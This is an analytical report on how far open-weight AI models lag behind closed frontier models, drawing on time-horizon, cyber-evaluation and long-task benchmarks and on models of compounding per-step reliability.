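The formula fits the 2025 data fairly well, although it assumes smooth growth and frontier horizons rise in jumps. Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon was slightly longer than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out 255 days earlier. With that lag and the 165-day doubling time that METR found on its first suite, the formula predicts a frontier horizon 2.9 times as long as Kimi K2 Thinking's, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 2.8 times as long. For R1-0528, the lag was 218 days, which gives a predicted ratio of 2.5, compared with a measured 3.0.

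By the same method, R1 was about four months behind when it came out, R1-0528 about seven, and gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking about eight. The lag seems to have grown during 2025, but these estimates are sensitive to small errors in the measured horizons. If R1-0528's horizon had been 26% longer, it would have matched o1's, and its lag would have been less than six months.

When horizons grow exponentially, a follower that stays a fixed number of months behind the frontier falls further behind in hours. For example, if the frontier's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the follower stays four months behind, the frontier's horizon is always about 2.2 times the follower's. When the frontier is at 2.7 hours, the follower is at 1.2, a gap of about an hour and a half. A year later they are at 27 and 12.5 hours, a gap of 14.5 hours, and after another year the gap would be about 146 hours. It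 can therefore be accurate to say both that open models are keeping up and that the gap is widening.

Someone choosing an agent for a three-day project needs to know the models' time horizons rather than how many months they lag behind the frontier. If frontier progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, even the ratio between the horizons grows. A four-month lag meant a 1.5-fold difference when horizons doubled every seven months.

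The same conversion also turns lags on general indexes into ratios. At the latest doubling time, scaling01's two estimates for Kimi K3, one and a half months and five months, would correspond to ratios of 1.3 and 2.6, and Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro would correspond to 1.5. These ratios are only illustrations, since a model can be further behind on long tasks than on an index that mixes them with short questions.

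### Mozilla's estimate

From a fit to METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones and says this implies a 1.74-fold difference in task length. It also gives task-length doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones.

The ratio of 1.74 is 2^(4.4/5.5), where 4.4 months is the lag and 5.5 months is the doubling time for closed models. That is the right doubling time to use, but 5.5 months is slow by recent standards. The same lag gives a ratio of 2.0 with the 4.3 months that METR had published in January, and 2.3 with the 3.6 months it reported after Mozilla's report came out.

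It's less clear which data Mozilla used to estimate the lag. Mozilla cites METR's enlarged suite, but that suite has no results for open models, so the fit for open models presumably uses the older results. Mozilla calls its computation a "simplified reproduction" and doesn't name the models in its summary. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of the eight open models' time horizons in the first table gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to Mozilla's 3.9, which suggests that Mozilla used much the same models.

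If so, the finding that open models are improving faster is fragile. Without the two Qwen models from 2024, the doubling time for the other six is about 6.8 months, longer than Mozilla's figure for closed models. The open trend rises most steeply from Qwen2-72B, at 2 minutes, to R1, at 27 minutes. Almost all of that rise is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI, so it took less improvement than a twelvefold increase normally would.

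Mozilla's numbers also don't fit well with its claim that open models reach the same level "four months later". If open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, the lag would keep shrinking instead of staying at four months. Closed models' 1.74-fold lead equals about 0.8 doublings, and open models would gain about 0.075 doublings a month, so they would catch up in about 11 months.

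The claim of a four-month lag can be checked against Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. With that lag, an open model would have reached 12 hours in June. But if open models started from Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes and doubled their horizon every 3.9 months, they would reach 12 hours in about January 2027, or perhaps a month sooner after allowing for the change of suite, which is a lag of ten or eleven months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take it literally.

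Mozilla adds that either kind of model can complete tasks under eight hours, and that neither can complete tasks over 12 hours. This treats a 50% horizon as a cut-off. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes. On a curve through its 50% and 80% horizons, it would fail about 44% of eight-hour tasks and complete about 40% of 24-hour ones.

METR's 2025 measurements imply that the DeepSeek models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking were four to eight months behind the frontier, so a lag of 4.4 months is still possible. If the best open models are still in that range, the frontier's time horizon is now about two to five times theirs. METR's data don't support even a rough estimate for models small enough to run on one graphics card.

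## Whether the gap grows from short questions to long tasks

Evaluators other than METR have tested newer open models on both short questions and long tasks. The best open models of 2026 are about three to six months behind the frontier on broad indexes, which combine many tests, and usually somewhat further behind on long computer-security exercises. The main study comparing small models on short and longer tasks includes tasks of only up to about ten steps.

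### Short questions and broad indexes

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is especially useful because one evaluator gave the same models very different kinds of test. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open model in the comparison, is small. CAISI ran both on its own servers and used versions of the closed models without their outer safety filters so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

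| Test | What it asks for | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | multiple-choice science answers | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | competition mathematics answers | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| FrontierScience | short answers to science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
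| PortBench | a program rewritten in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive | solutions to hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The open models are practically level with frontier models on science and mathematics questions. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 and Mythos Preview 95.0. This parity depends partly on a prompt from Z.ai that CAISI used to set out the format of the answer. Without it, scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower.

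On PortBench, the open models scored a little over half as much as the two closed ones. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is private, which may account for some of the difference. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

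Raschka used a broad index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, to measure how many days open models lag behind closed ones. The index keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind. In Raschka's data, the lag at release shows no clear trend since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

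Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own index. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

Small models are further behind even on these mixed tests. The hosted version of a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. It was released in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.3. The small model's score is uncertain by about five points either way, but a lag of around ten months fits an earlier finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that, in 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

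### A constant gap can look like a growing one

Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and another has one of two hours, and success falls with task length as steeply as it did for o3 (b = 0.63). METR's curve then gives them success rates of 99.6% and 98.7% on one-minute tasks, a difference too small to measure on most tests. On eight-hour tasks the rates are 50% and 22%, and on 64-hour tasks they are 13% and 4%.

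The difference in percentage points grows and then shrinks as tasks get longer, even though one model's horizon is always four times the other's. At every length, the stronger model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 3.5 times the weaker model's. So one should expect a tie on short questions and a large gap on long tasks even if the underlying gap never changes. To show that the underlying gap widens, one has to show that the ratio of odds grows.

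The gap seems to grow in CAISI's results. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about twice GLM-5.2's on GPQA Diamond and about five times as high on PortBench. The comparison is rough because the GPQA difference is small enough to be chance, and a PortBench score is the share of hidden test cases that a program passes, not the share of whole tasks completed.

### Short and long tasks in computer security

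In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more direct comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The shorter part has 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, the highest meant for people with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

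The longer part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model in security even at release.

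If horizons in security double as fast as on METR's recent suites, a four-month lag means a twofold difference in task length, and a seven-month lag means a three- to fourfold difference. But AISI treats the network exercises as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. It may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have lost the ability to plan and keep going after so much work. AISI says it made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

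The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the exercise cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. About 70 full runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost as much as one with an Opus model, but the extra runs help only if some of them get past the point where the model usually stalls.

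AISI measured security lags of 6 to 10 months behind frontier models for open models released between January and September 2025. By mid-2026, the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months. AISI warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Later in July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models finished it in six and seven. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 had tied with GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond.

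The assessment also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a browser component into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome the test measures on none of 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

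The security firm Irregular tested Kimi K3 separately and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 performed strongly on bounded tasks. It was also the first open model the firm had tested to solve any scenario in a suite of multi-stage scenarios, where GLM-5.2 had solved none. But it solved nothing in the firm's hardest suite, which uses real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about security knowledge than about staying coherent and recovering from setbacks over long sessions.

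Its results don't suggest that the gap is permanent, though. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the multi-stage scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months. By October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

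Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 match the pattern in CAISI's results for the previous model. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the leading closed models on CyberGym, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as a test of finding known weaknesses. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. On a third test, which had a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 247.

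GLM-5.3 was nearly level with a slightly older closed model, however, even on the hard tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives Anthropic's scores for ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. This puts the lag on such demanding work at five months or less, which does not exceed the lag on general indexes.

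Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's security index. That lag is two to three months longer than the lenient estimate of four months on Epoch's general index, but at most one month longer than the stricter estimate of six.

### The same task with more to read

Security exercises differ from science questions in much more than length. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) avoids that problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of material. In one of its 15 office-style tasks, an agent has to collect the dates of all final exams from course pages and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. A program varies the number of courses. The researchers tested each model on 75 examples at each size, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of material. All seven models come from late 2025.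 The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (open) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
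| GLM-4.7 (open) | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

With 8,000 tokens, the closed models average 77% and the open ones 75%. The averages fall to 31% and 12% with 128,000 tokens, and to 18% and 5% with 256,000. The ratio of the closed models' odds to the open models' odds also grows, from about 1.2 to about 4, unlike in the example with two fixed horizons.

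When they had more to read, models also made kinds of mistakes that they rarely made on the short versions. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Others forgot an instruction about a file's format or miscopied a number they had read correctly. The closed models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash retrieved far more of the material than the open models.

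Differences in context window size probably contributed to the widening gap. The open models could hold between 130,000 and 260,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 could hold 400,000 and Gemini 3 Flash over a million. When a run grew too long for a model, the scaffold cut off the oldest part. Opus 4.5 had the same 200,000-token window as GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and its odds of success relative to theirs didn't grow. Its odds were nearly eight times GLM-4.7's at 8,000 tokens and about four times at 128,000. The widening therefore comes entirely from the two closed models with the largest windows. Window size can't be the whole explanation, since Kimi K2 Thinking had a larger window than Opus 4.5 and did worst of all on the long versions.

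Zeng and colleagues also found that the scaffold changes the gap. At 128,000 tokens, they let models write short programs that call the tools and return only the final result, so the models had much less to read. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 10.7% to 24.0% and GPT-5.2 from 38.7% to 49.3%, so GPT-5.2 scored about twice as high as DeepSeek, down from 3.6 times. A tool for storing notes widened the gap, because it lowered DeepSeek's score and raised GPT-5.2's.

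### Small models on a ladder of tasks

All the open models in these comparisons are large. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 smaller open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-5 for comparison. It has 30 tasks in six tiers, and each tier adds one new demand. The best small model overall was a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The table shows the percentage of runs that each model passed.

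| What the tier adds | Most steps allowed | Gemma 4 (26 billion) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Calling one tool | 2 | 100 | 98 |
| Using one result in a second call | 4 | 73 | 82 |
| Choosing what to do based on a result | 6 | 53 | 51 |
| Combining sources that conflict | 8 | 40 | 42 |
| Planning under lasting constraints | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All tiers | | 60.0 | 59.6 |

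Overall, the two models are equal to within the ten-point margin the researchers set in advance. GPT-5 did better on the last tier, and the difference is statistically significant. This is the pattern to expect if small models keep up on short tasks but fall behind on long ones.

It is weak support, though. GPT-5 passed only 5 of its 49 runs on that tier, or about 10%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 passed 16%, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Each tier has only five tasks, so a single task can change a model's score by 20 points. All of GPT-5's failures on the easiest tier came from one task, which it failed every time. Larger models also did not consistently do better. The 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 passed 4% of runs on the last tier, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model passed none.

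The two main models failed in different ways on the planning tasks. Gemma 4 mostly ran out of steps or tried to use tools that didn't exist, while GPT-5 mostly gave up early or made a plan and didn't carry it out. Some failures were easy to fix. Telling Ministral 3 explicitly that it must submit its decision raised its successes on one task from zero to five out of five runs. The same sentence did not help the four other models the researchers tried it on, including GPT-5 and Gemma 4.

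GPT-5 was also nine months old when the study came out, so a model that matches it has matched an earlier frontier. Tasks in the "long-horizon" tier take about ten tool calls, far fewer than a 20-hour exercise would, so the study can't show how a 26-billion-parameter model performs after several hundred steps.

### Length or difficulty

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so models may fall behind on them for reasons that have little to do with length. AISI's narrow tasks offer some evidence against this. GLM-5.2 was four months behind at all four levels of difficulty, and its lag grew only on the long exercise. If difficulty alone explained that growth, the lag should also have grown from the easiest narrow tasks to the hardest. However, the hardest level had just eight tasks, so AISI could easily have missed a modest increase there.

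ExploitBench is evidence that difficulty widens the gap. Each task involves a single flaw, yet Kimi K3 trailed the top US models by 44 percentage points, a wider gap than on the 32-step exercise, where it completed 53% of the steps and they completed 89%. These tasks aren't short for an agent, though. CAISI allowed up to 300 turns per flaw in one of its own runs of the test.

Open models can also lag well behind on short tasks. Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the same lag as in security. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four in security, the opposite of what we would expect if long agentic work were the main weakness. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind on a general index, and it was also about four months behind on METR's time horizons. The lag varies at least as much between subjects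 as between short and long tasks, and the differences between subjects probably depend on what each developer chose to train for.

The evidence that large open models fall further behind as work gets longer is therefore moderate at best. It is clearest when the models have more material to read, but the size of the context window accounts for some of that effect. The large gaps in raw scores matter to anyone choosing an agent, but a constant lag of several months would produce most of them. The evidence shows that small models start with a longer lag, but there is very little evidence on whether it grows with task length.

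A fairly simple experiment could help separate the effect of a task's length from the difficulty of its steps. An evaluator could start GLM-5.2 at step 12 of The Last Ones, with the first 11 steps already complete and a short summary of their results. If it still got stuck, the step itself was too hard. If it carried on, the length of the task had caused the earlier stall.

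## Why small differences in reliability add up over a long task

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If one model is slightly more likely than another to get each step right, the difference hardly shows on a single question, but it can determine which model finishes a task of a hundred steps. This explains much of why models that nearly tie on short tests can differ widely on long ones. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives only a rough estimate, because real agents depart from it in several ways, some of which make long tasks harder than it predicts and some easier.

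### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, its per-step reliability. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then

P = p^n

Setting P to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

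| Per-step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

On a test of 200 one-step questions, a model with 99% reliability would make about two mistakes and a model with 99.5% reliability about one. That difference is too small to rank them, but the second model can complete tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success. When reliability per step is close to 100%, the task length that a model has a 50% chance of completing is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

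*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Going from 69 steps to 138 takes half a percentage point of extra reliability, and the next doubling takes only a quarter of a point. A small model that halves its error rate also doubles the length of task it can finish, so the formula doesn't imply that the gap between small and frontier models is permanent.

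### Six stages of work on a command line

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces 105 tasks in which an agent works on real software through a command line. Most of the tasks have six stages. Each stage starts from the state the agent left at the end of the previous one, and a run ends at the first stage the agent fails.

Among runs that reached a given stage, an average of 88% passed it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% with the open model GLM-5.3-Flash. Raising these rates to the sixth power predicts that 46% and 16% of runs would pass all six stages, and the measured shares were 47% and 16%. A 14-point difference per stage therefore became a nearly threefold difference over the whole task. The same formula gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a 50% chance of passing 5.4 such stages in a row, and GLM-5.3-Flash a 50% chance of passing 2.3.

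Huang and colleagues calculate the per-stage figure as a geometric mean of the pass rates at successive stages, so its sixth power must be close to the share of runs that pass all six. The close match therefore doesn't test the formula, because a model whose reliability fell from stage to stage would have matched just as closely. The study does show how large the effect of compounding is on realistic work.

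The results for all six models are less tidy than a contest between open and closed:

| Model | Weights | Whole tasks passed | Average share of stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 40% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | open | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 20% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open | 17% | 38% |

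DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best open model tested, came within seven points of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best closed model tested, and passed twice as many tasks as GPT-6 Luna. The open models differed from one another by more than DeepSeek did from Sonnet. The comparison leaves out the strongest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches the frontier.

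Huang and colleagues also distinguish two ways of counting a task's steps. Its work is the number of operations it needs, and its depth is the number of turns that have to happen one after another because the agent must read one result before choosing the next command. An agent can put a hundred independent operations into a single script. To estimate depth, the researchers told two models how many turns they had and looked for the smallest limit at which either one passed.

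Many tasks that look long are shallow by this measure. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89% of the sampled tasks that a reference model could solve needed at most three turns, compared with none of the new tasks. Among tasks from existing sets written or checked by people, models did worse on those that were both deep and required a lot of work, but either one alone made little difference. A good score on a shallow test with long solutions is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep going for many dependent steps.

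### A constant rate of failure

METR measures tasks in human time and doesn't count steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, adapted the compounding idea to this scale by treating each minute of human work as a step. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, its success rate on a task that takes a person t minutes is

P = 0.5^(t / h)

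where h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with even odds of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

The constant-failure-rate model has only one free parameter, so it predicts fixed ratios between horizons, which METR's two-parameter curve does not. The 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the METR paper that Ord analysed, the 80% horizon was about 0.25 of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

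Later figures fit a constant failure rate less well. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.22 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.12 for the open model DeepSeek-R1-0528. A constant failure rate would have given them 80% horizons of about 30 and 10 minutes, but METR estimated about 20 and just under 4. The estimate for R1-0528 is too noisy to be strong evidence alone, but all 22 models in METR's June 2025 data have ratios between 0.12 and 0.29, below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate would give.

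The ratio does not separate open from closed models. DeepSeek-V3 had 0.21 and OpenAI's o1 had 0.15.

### What the mismatch implies

A ratio below 0.32 means that success falls more gradually with task length than it would under a constant failure rate. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different success rates at other task lengths. The model with the lower ratio fails more often on short tasks and should succeed more often on very long ones.

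One possible reason is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because they tend to misunderstand it in the early steps. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. A shape value of 1 means a constant rate, and lower values mean a falling one. Hamilton got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. Every model's value was below 1, which persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

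Hamilton also found that more capable models had lower failure rates, but no consistent difference in how those rates changed over the course of a task. If that is right, scaling makes agents less error-prone without making them more like people, who rarely fail once they are well into a task. Hamilton cautions against drawing strong conclusions from so little data, and the sizes of most closed models are unpublished.

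The other possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy for a model and half are nearly impossible, and its failure rate is constant within each task. The hard tasks lower its success rate even at short lengths, while the easy ones keep the rate up at long lengths. The combined curve then looks as though the failure rate were falling, even though it doesn't fall on any individual task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

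Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as in METR's figures for both o3 and R1-0528, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or a mixture of tasks on which the rate rises.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one of the same kind that is twice as long. If the rate falls as the agent progresses, completing the task twice is harder, because the agent has to get through the riskier early part again. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to compare the two. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five frontier models in the data from METR's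 first suite, completing a task twice was easier than completing one twice as long, which suggests that the rate rises.

This result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, including that longer tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases for their length as shorter ones. On METR's second suite, the result disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. Even a rising rate might just mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than human time does. Still, differences between tasks explain the low ratios better, and they also fit the consistent passes and failures that METR found in GPT-5's repeated runs.

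R1-0528's ratio of 0.12 may reflect a wider spread of strengths and weaknesses than o3's, or an error in METR's estimate, so it is not good evidence that the model is unusually prone to mistakes partway through a task.

The choice of curve matters most for work that has to succeed nearly every time. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although both fit the available data about equally well. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't work out from a model's published 50% horizon how long a task the model can handle that reliably.

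### Pure execution, with the plan given

To test whether per-step reliability stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main experiment, they tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

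All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant 99% reliability per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Within each family, larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even where both were nearly perfect at a single step. This is the clearest evidence that larger models are better at sustaining long tasks, separately from any advantage in knowledge or planning, and that a short test can miss this entirely.

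Reliability also fell as the run went on, which breaks the formula's assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake carried forward can't by itself explain the fall. They tested two other explanations by rewriting the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the growing amount of text accounted for part of the fall. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and inserting more of them lowered it more. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text with whatever seems most likely, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

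Larger models handled long histories better. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But like smaller models, they got worse when the history contained errors, so size alone did not eliminate this effect, known as self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer kept earlier mistakes from making Qwen3 models less accurate. At turn 100, these models were as accurate with a history of entirely wrong answers as with an error-free one. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking models to check their previous total was less effective, because they made mistakes in the checking and used up their context windows.

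Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. Without it, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could reliably add more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who can't afford a larger model can therefore get some of this kind of reliability by using more inference compute, though GPT-5's lead shows that reasoning models still differ widely.

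The task is artificial and would be trivial for any agent with a calculator. To check more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, drawn from three agent tests. They judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating the same useless search. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The main experiment used models from 2025, and many agents now reason by default, so the effect of size is probably more relevant today than self-conditioning.

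### Recovering from mistakes

The formula assumes every mistake is fatal, which is too pessimistic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps end in lasting failure. An agent with 99% per-step reliability that repairs half its errors is therefore as likely to finish a task as one with 99.5% reliability that repairs none.

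*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents operating desktop software recovered from 55% of 1,202 errors without help. On web tasks, they recovered from 33% of 201 errors. Most recoveries were quick, but one took 78 steps.

Small models may be much worse at recovering from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) analysed Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on two tests of multi-step tool use. The model made errors in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other, and repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. At 99% per-step reliability, a model that repaired 19% of its errors would have an even chance of completing an 85-step task, while one that repaired 55% would have an even chance of completing a 153-step task. The two repair rates come from different tests and use different definitions of an error, so the comparison illustrates how much recovery matters but doesn't measure the effect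 of model size.

How agents respond to an error also varies with ability. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of office software tasks, the better-scoring models tended to check what an action required or break it into smaller steps, and the weaker ones to try the same thing again. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a similar change between an early GPT-4 and a later model. The stronger group in *Agent-Diff* included DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, so closed models aren't the only ones that recover well from errors.

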